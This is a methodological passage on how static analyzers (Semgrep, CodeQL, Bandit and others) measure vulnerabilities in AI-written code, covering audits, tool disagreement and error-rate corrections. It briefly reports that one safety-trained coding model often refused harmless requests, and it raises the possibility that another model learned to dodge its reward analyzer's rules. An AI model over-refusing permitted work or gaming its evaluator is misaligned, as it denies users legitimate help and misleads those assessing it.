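An auditor can look for missing checks by first working out what the application is supposed to allow. Deng and colleagues audited 200 live web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. They audited each application four times, using two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each with two sets of security instructions.

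The audits produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and removing problems that AI-written commits had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether a visitor's input could reach the flaw, looked for protections along the way and tried a harmless attack on the live site, leaving 1,287. Two of the researchers independently examined each remaining case in the code and on the site, and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. The kappa for agreement between them was 0.87.

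Broken access control was the largest group, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. It includes missing authorization checks like the one in the delete button. Another 176 vulnerabilities were authentication failures, such as the login without a password. Together, the two groups make up 43% of the total. Sajadi and colleagues, who started from static analyzers' alerts and studied very different programs, most often confirmed command injection and eval injection in Llama's patches.

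The audit doesn't show how many of the 1,186 vulnerabilities a scanner would have missed. Deng and colleagues did not run a static analyzer separately for comparison, and one of their sets of instructions included conventional analyzers. Scanners might well have found many of the 199 injection flaws. Scanning the same 200 applications and matching the alerts to the audit's findings would measure this directly.

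The agents may have missed vulnerabilities too. Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the agents' reports, and found nothing that the agents hadn't. Because the sample was only 20 applications, such audits could still find something new in as many as about 15% of applications. The agents also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application. The models may have learned about many of these flaws in training because they are public, although some became public only after training.

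### What a clean scan shows

A clean scan shows that one version of a tool, with one set of rules, found no match in the code it received. This can be good evidence that a specific pattern is absent. If Bandit reports nothing, the code is unlikely to contain a plain call to `subprocess.run` with `shell=True`, unless someone has told Bandit to ignore that line. But a clean scan is almost no evidence that the code stops users from deleting each other's images. A differential scan with no new alerts shows even less, because the old code may still contain many weaknesses.

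A clean scan is also less reassuring when weaknesses are common. Firouzi and Ghafari found the target weakness in 39% of the programs they labelled by hand. Among those that neither Semgrep nor CodeQL flagged, about 30% still had it.

### Why overlap between tools can't reveal every miss

It's tempting to estimate the number of missed weaknesses from the overlap between two tools. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. If one tool finds *a* real weaknesses, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, then:

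estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose Semgrep finds 40 real weaknesses in a set of agent diffs and CodeQL finds 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 60. Together the tools found 50 different weaknesses, so they seem to have missed ten.

The formula assumes that the tools find weaknesses independently and that a given tool is equally likely to find each weakness. If the diffs also contain 40 missing authorization checks that neither tool can detect, the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100.

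Estimating the total number of weaknesses from the overlap between two tools can give too low a number when the tools use the same patterns. If Bandit and Semgrep each find 40 weaknesses and 38 are the same, the estimate is only 42. This suggests that the tools missed almost nothing, but the overlap may only mean that their rules are alike. When tools specialize in different weaknesses, their small overlap makes the estimate too high.

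The human labels on Firouzi and Ghafari's programs provide a test of the formula. Semgrep correctly flagged about 226 weak programs and CodeQL about 144, with 126 flagged by both, which gives an estimate of 258 weak programs in total. The reviewers found 421. A researcher who trusted the estimate would think Semgrep had found 88% of the weak programs, when it had found 54%.

Adding more tools helps only if they can detect different things. Cao and colleagues also ran two other analyzers on the rewrites that had hidden a flaw from CodeQL. Of the rewrites suitable for all three tools, 53% hid the flaw from all three. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 known passwords and keys exposed by live web applications. Of these, 27 (13.9%) escaped all nine scanners and had been found only by manual analysis.

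Reviewing a random sample of the changes that had no new alerts is a better way to estimate how many vulnerabilities analyzers miss. These changes matter because there are so many. Liu and colleagues found no new security alert in about 297,000 AI-written commits. If 2% of those introduced a vulnerability, that would be about 5,900 commits, more than the 5,142 that had an alert.

Suppose a study has 10,000 changes without new alerts, and reviewers find vulnerabilities in 6 of 300 chosen at random. The best estimate for all 10,000 is 200 vulnerable changes, with a 95% interval of about 90 to 430. Reviewing the 300 changes would take one person about 50 hours at ten minutes each. Ten minutes may be too short to notice a missing permission check in an unfamiliar project, so the true number could be higher.

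## How much the result depends on the choice of tool

AI-written code can look better or worse than human code depending on the analyzer. The clearest case is in the first version of the paper by Sajadi and colleagues, which lists the new alerts separately for each of three tools. All three scanned the same patches, written by Llama 3.3 and human developers for the same 21,294 issues.

| Counted by | Llama 3.3 | Developers | Ratio |
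|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semgrep alerts | 323 | 9 | 36 |
| CodeQL alerts | 62 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Bandit alerts | 1,055 | 1,348 | 0.8 |
| All alerts | 1,440 | 1,398 | 1.03 |
| Files that passed the vote | 185 | 17 | 11 |

A researcher who owned only Semgrep would have reported that Llama added 36 times as many alerts as the developers. With only CodeQL the ratio would have been 1.5, and with only Bandit the developers would have looked worse. (The text of that version gives other figures for Bandit, but only those in its table add up to the published totals.)

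The tools disagree by more than chance would explain. If alerts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 19 to 69 for Semgrep's ratio, 0.72 to 0.85 for Bandit's, and 1.0 to 2.2 for CodeQL's. CodeQL's interval barely excludes a ratio of 1, and its true interval is wider because alerts tend to cluster in a few patches.

### Where the three answers come from

Bandit and Semgrep share many rules, yet Bandit reported 1,348 problems in the developers' patches and Semgrep reported nine. Test files may be part of the reason. One Bandit rule reports every `assert` statement, and Python tests are full of them, while Semgrep skips folders named `test` or `tests` by default. The developers' patches came from whole pull requests, which often include new tests, whereas Llama received only the files that the developers' fix had changed. If the study's scans worked this way, many of the problems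 Bandit reported in the developers' patches would be `assert` statements in tests. This is a guess, but sorting the alerts by rule and folder would show whether it is right.

Turning off a single rule could change the result a lot. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of the developers' Bandit alerts and 100 of Llama's came from `assert` statements, turning off the rule that flags them would change Bandit's ratio from 0.8 to 2.7.

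Adding up the three tools' alerts gives Bandit much more weight than the other two. Bandit produced 73% of Llama's alerts and 96% of the developers', so the combined ratio of 1.03 mostly reflects Bandit's results.

In the vote, Bandit's alerts alone are not enough to pass a file. A file needs alerts from two tools, so every passing file must have at least one from Semgrep or CodeQL. Those two tools raised 50 alerts on the developers' patches and 385 on Llama's, which limits how many files could pass in each group. The two groups also passed on different pairs of tools. Most of Llama's passing files had alerts from only Bandit and Semgrep. Semgrep raised only 9 alerts on the developers' patches, so at least 8 of their 17 passing files must have had alerts from Bandit and CodeQL instead.

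In the same table, OpenHands had far more alerts on the test set than the agents HoneyComb and AutoCodeRover, whichever tool was used, although many of its alerts were in leftover files. Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit gave 447, 64 and 1,383 alerts for OpenHands; 19, 3 and 37 for HoneyComb; and 5, 3 and 12 for AutoCodeRover. The order of HoneyComb and AutoCodeRover is less certain. HoneyComb had three to four times as many alerts as AutoCodeRover with Semgrep and Bandit, the same number with CodeQL, and fewer files after the vote (two against three).

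### One instruction, three verdicts

Whether a safety measure seems to work can also depend on the tool. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) gave ten language models 84 programming tasks in C and C++. Each model did the tasks twice, once told "You are a helpful assistant" and once told that it was good at writing secure code. They then scanned all the code with CodeQL; Snyk Code, a commercial analyzer; and CodeShield, a Meta tool for checking AI-written code.

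With the security instruction, the number of weakness types detected fell from 37 to 29 for CodeQL and from 3 to 2 for CodeShield, but rose from 10 to 12 for Snyk. The tools had very different coverage. Snyk had 31 rules for C and C++ and CodeShield had 23, while the researchers ran CodeQL with its extended set of security queries.

The number of types is a poor measure, though, because one stray alert can add a type. Adding up the published counts for each type gives a different picture:

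- Snyk's alerts fell slightly, from 90 to 85, although the number of types rose.
- CodeShield flagged more files, 43 instead of 36, although the number of types fell.
- CodeQL flagged 187 of 836 files with the ordinary instruction and 181 of 810 with the security instruction, which is 22% both times.

So the instruction made little or no difference by two of these counts and made things somewhat worse by the third. Much of the apparent improvement in CodeQL's count, from 37 types to 29, comes from labelling. Three of the types that disappeared (CWE-192, CWE-197 and CWE-681) had each occurred only once, all in the ordinary code of the same model, Codegemma, and were probably three labels on a single alert.

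CWE labels also make the tools seem to disagree more than they do. Of the 49 types that at least one tool found, only five were found by two tools and none by all three. But some of these types overlap. Snyk's most common type was CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow), CodeShield's was CWE-119 (the general category for operations outside a memory buffer), and CodeQL often reported CWE-120 (copying data into a buffer without checking its size). If two tools report the same faulty line under different CWE numbers, a comparison by number counts that as a disagreement.

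The tools also ranked the models differently. With the ordinary instruction, CodeQL flagged 34% of the files by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the highest share of any model, and 10% of those by Llama 2, the lowest. Snyk reported nothing in Gemini's files and found more weakness types in Llama 2's than in any other model's. Much of this difference comes from one kind of alert. CodeQL reported 38 places where Gemini's code didn't properly check a function's return value, and Snyk reported no weakness of that type for any model.

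CodeQL also has to compile C and C++ code before it can analyze it. A file that doesn't compile produces no alerts and therefore looks clean. Gemini, Llama 2 and CodeLlama had the most files that failed to compile, so their CodeQL results cover less of their code than the other models' do. These are all old models, and little can be inferred about current ones from the percentages, but any agent's C code would also look clean if it didn't compile.

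### Rules and thresholds belong to the tool

To repeat a measurement made with Semgrep, a researcher needs to know the version, the rules, the severity threshold and which folders were skipped. Even with the same version, the results can change if the rules are set to `auto`, because Semgrep then downloads them from an online registry that changes over time.

*SecDrift* tested whether models write safer code when the prompt mentions an industry such as nuclear power or banking. At least one of the two tools, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding. Counting only programs that both tools flagged reduced the gap to 1.1 points. The choice of rule therefore changed the size of the gap, but the gap was not statistically significant under either rule.

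Most of the shrinkage probably came from one Bandit rule. Semgrep's agreement with Bandit varied greatly by weakness type:

| Weakness type | Flagged by Bandit | Also flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insecure deserialization (CWE-502) | 410 | 315 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 65 | 48 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 40 | 0 |

The 40 path traversal flags came from rule B108, which looks for hard-coded temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Whether a program mentions `/tmp` doesn't show whether it lets someone access files outside the intended folder. The rule flagged 16% of the neutral programs written for the path traversal task but only 1.4% of the industry ones. Leaving out that task reduces the overall gap to 1.2 points, almost the same as the gap when both tools must agree.

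Raising Bandit's confidence threshold from low to medium changed nothing, because every alert already had at least medium confidence. A researcher who reported only this check might conclude that the result did not depend on the settings.

Adding Semgrep to Bandit also didn't raise the flag rate, because Semgrep flagged no program that Bandit had missed. For six of the nine weakness types, neither tool flagged anything. Two reviewers read 90 of the programs for those six types and found 24 with vulnerabilities that both tools had missed. These included 14 of the 15 programs that were supposed to avoid cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

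Replacing the analyzer can also change what a well-known benchmark measures. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write safer code and tested it on CyberSecEval, a set of prompts from Meta whose original scoring relies on pattern matching. They considered that scoring inaccurate and used Amazon's CodeGuru instead, set to report problems of medium severity and above. This may well be an improvement, but their scores can't be compared with CyberSecEval scores from other papers as a result.

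They used CodeQL for another benchmark, CodeLMSec. The table gives results for versions of Qwen2.5-14B trained by three methods. The last row is for CWEval, which requires code to both work and be secure.

| Benchmark and judge | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CyberSecEval, CodeGuru | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec, CodeQL | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
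| CWEval, tests and CodeQL | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |

SafeCoder is one point behind ProSec on the benchmark that uses CodeGuru and 46 points ahead on the one that uses CodeQL. Not all of this difference can be attributed to the analyzers, because the two benchmarks also use different prompts. Scanning the answers to both sets of prompts with both tools would separate the two effects. Refusals also affect the results. Liu, Diwan and colleagues found that SafeCoder's model often refused harmless requests, and an analyzer can't find vulnerabilities in an answer that contains no code. SafeCoder came last on CWEval, which counts a refusal as a failure.

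Using a second analyzer helps here. The PurpCode model learned from rewards based on CodeGuru's reports, so a high CodeGuru score could mean only that it had learned to avoid triggering CodeGuru's rules. Its large gain on CodeLMSec, which was measured with a different tool, is better evidence of a real change, although its CWEval score rose by only four points.

### Do the errors cancel?

Researchers who compare agents with people often argue that a tool's mistakes don't matter much if the same tool scans both groups. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* makes this argument carefully. It pairs each human function with AI versions written from the same description, and compares results only within one tool and one programming language. A rule that raises many false alarms then raises them for every author, so they should cancel out. This is a much better design than comparing a CodeQL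 figure from one study with a Bandit figure from another.

The remaining risk, according to the researchers, is that a rule may be more accurate on one author's style than on another's. Their example is a warning about Python names that start with an underscore, which by convention are for internal use. Human code from mature projects often uses such names, so the rule's mistakes would mainly affect human-written code.

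A little algebra shows what cancels and what doesn't. For one group of changes, let:

- *p* be the true share of changes that contain a weakness
- *Se*, the sensitivity, be the share of those changes that the tool flags (this is recall, counted in changes)
- *Sp*, the specificity, be the share of clean changes that the tool leaves unflagged

Then the share of changes that the tool flags is:

observed rate = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

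The first part is the weak changes that the tool catches, and the second is the clean changes that it wrongly flags.

Suppose that 10% of agents' changes and 5% of people's contain a weakness, and that the tool has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9 for both:

- Agents: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 14%
- People: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 12%

The scan puts the two groups in the right order, but it makes agents look only 1.17 times as likely to add a weakness when they are actually twice as likely. If the tool's error rates are the same for both groups, the difference between them shrinks by the factor *Se* + *Sp* − 1. That factor is 0.4 here, so a difference of five percentage points becomes two. The difference keeps its direction as long as the tool does better than guessing. Ratios are distorted more, because false alarms add a similar amount to both groups' rates and pull the ratio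 towards 1.

Now suppose agents write in a more uniform style that triggers slightly fewer false alarms, so specificity is 0.93 for agents and still 0.9 for people. The agents' observed rate becomes 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.07 = 11.3%. People are still at 12%, so they now look worse than agents even though they are the safer group.

A small increase in specificity for agents alone, from 0.90 to about 0.92, is enough to produce a tie. Sensitivity would have to fall much further, from 0.5 to 0.3, to have the same effect, because there are nine clean changes for every weak one. False alarms on clean code therefore matter most for fairness between groups.

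The formula also implies that if each tool had the same error rates for Llama and for the developers, and all three checked for the same weaknesses, their comparisons of the two groups would all come out in the same direction, apart from chance. Bandit and Semgrep gave opposite results, so either they were measuring different things or at least one of them had different error rates for the two groups.

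### Size changes the error rates

Even a rule that ignores coding style can have different error rates for two groups, because a longer change gives it more chances to be wrong. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, the median human pull request has 52 lines and the median Claude Code pull request has 495. A tool that wrongly matches one clean line in 5,000 would wrongly flag about 1% of clean 52-line changes and about 9% of clean 495-line changes.

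In the paired comparison of functions, the AI versions were about half as long as the human ones. This strengthens the conclusion for Python and Java, where the models had 1.4 to 6.5 times as many flagged samples as people did, even though shorter code has fewer places for a false positive.

In C, length has the opposite effect. Human code had 13,565 high-severity alerts, compared with 5,941 for OpenAI's gpt-oss (56% fewer) and 6,580 for Qwen (51% fewer). This is about what one would expect if the two models had written half as much code of the same quality. The third model, DeepSeek-Coder, had only 15% fewer alerts than the human code.

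A newer model removes most of the difference in length. The same researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 difficult tasks, and its Python functions were almost as long as the human ones. Semgrep flagged 28.0% of its Python answers and 15.5% of the human ones. (They had chosen the tasks because earlier models triggered alerts on them, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.)

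Nobody measured Semgrep's error rates on these answers, but we can estimate how high they would have to be to explain the gap. If 10% of the answers in each group were actually weak and Semgrep caught half of them, it would have to wrongly flag 26% of Claude's clean answers but only 12% of people's. That isn't impossible, but it would require a strong interaction between Semgrep's rules and Claude's style.

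### Correcting the observed rate

If a researcher knows the error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With the agents' observed rate of 14%, this gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.4, or 10%. When specificity differs between the groups, each group needs its own value. For an observed agent rate of 11.3%, a specificity of 0.93 gives the correct 10%, but using the people's value of 0.9 gives about 3%, which would make agents look even safer than the uncorrected scan did.

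Using error rates from another study is risky for the same reason. Semgrep wrongly flagged about 31% of the safe programs that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled by hand. It flagged only 15.5% of the human Python answers, so correcting that result with the 31% rate would give a negative number of weak answers.

The correction also needs a lot of data. Suppose reviewers find 300 clean changes and the tool has flagged 30 of them. The estimated specificity is 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.93. If the observed rate is 14%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 16%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. Estimating the specificity to within one percentage point would take about 3,500 clean changes for each group.

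It's cheaper to review changes from the study itself, some flagged and some not, and use a simpler formula:

*p* = (share flagged × precision) + (share not flagged × share of those that are weak)

In the example, reviewers would find a weakness in about 36% of the agents' flagged changes and 6% of the unflagged ones. Reviewing 300 of each would give an estimate of about 10% for the true rate, give or take 2.4 points. Each group would need 600 reviews, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes per change.

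### Agents and people by weakness type

*Not All Agents Are Equal* compares agents with people for eight weakness types. It found at least one suspicious pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The study reports the differences as odds ratios, where the odds are the share of pull requests with a pattern divided by the share without it. A ratio below 1 means the pattern was rarer in agents' code.

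| Pattern | Agents | People | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Any of the eight types | 2.9% | 4.6% | 0.63 | 0.47 to 0.85 |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | 0.9% | 2.2% | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.62 |
| `eval` and similar calls (CWE-95) | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.56 |

The other types showed no clear difference. The intervals account for chance but not for errors by the detector, which matches text patterns without checking where data comes from or whether a line is live code.

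In an early version of the detector, the pattern for path traversal also matched the relative paths that programmers use to import their own files, which inflated the count for that type about 150-fold. Any group that wrote more code with such imports would have looked much more dangerous. The study's author noticed the error, restricted the pattern to calls that open files, and tested the list of patterns on patches with planted flaws. This test can show that the patterns find what they are meant to find, but it doesn't measure how often they match harmless code, or whether they do so more often in people's code than in agents'.

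For rare patterns, a small difference in specificity between the groups is enough to produce these results. Suppose 0.5% of pull requests in both groups really contained a credential, and the detector caught 60% of them. A specificity of 99.4% for agents and 98.1% for people would then produce the observed 0.9% and 2.2%. Both specificities would look excellent in a validation study, but the whole difference between the groups would come from false positives.

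The share of matches that are genuine could easily differ between agents and people. People may write more tests with made-up passwords such as `password = "secret123"`, while agents may more often read the password from the environment. Reading it from the environment is the better habit, but a made-up test password isn't a vulnerability. Sakib and colleagues found that only 27% of the credentials that their language models reported in agents' pull requests were genuine, so this share could differ considerably between the two groups. If matches in agents' code were genuine 2.4 times as often as matches in people's code, the two groups would have equal shares of pull requests with a genuine match.

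The result for `eval` rests on only about 15 pull requests by agents and 10 by people. A text pattern for this type can also match harmless calls, such as `model.eval()` in PyTorch, a machine learning library, or `pattern.exec(text)`, which searches text in JavaScript. If five of the ten human cases were harmless calls like these and none of the agents' were, the shares would be 0.4% for people and 0.2% for agents, too close to distinguish with so few cases.

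Other evidence on credentials is mixed. The reviewers in *SecDrift* read 15 AI-written programs for a task that invited hard-coded credentials and found all 15 safe. But *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, which used Semgrep, lists hard-coded credentials among the problems that were more common in AI-written code. The models, tasks and tools all differ, so the published figures aren't enough to tell which of these explains the different results.

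The detector matched a credential in about 70 pull requests by agents and 27 by people. At five minutes each, one person could check them all in about eight hours and see whether the matches are correct equally often in both groups.
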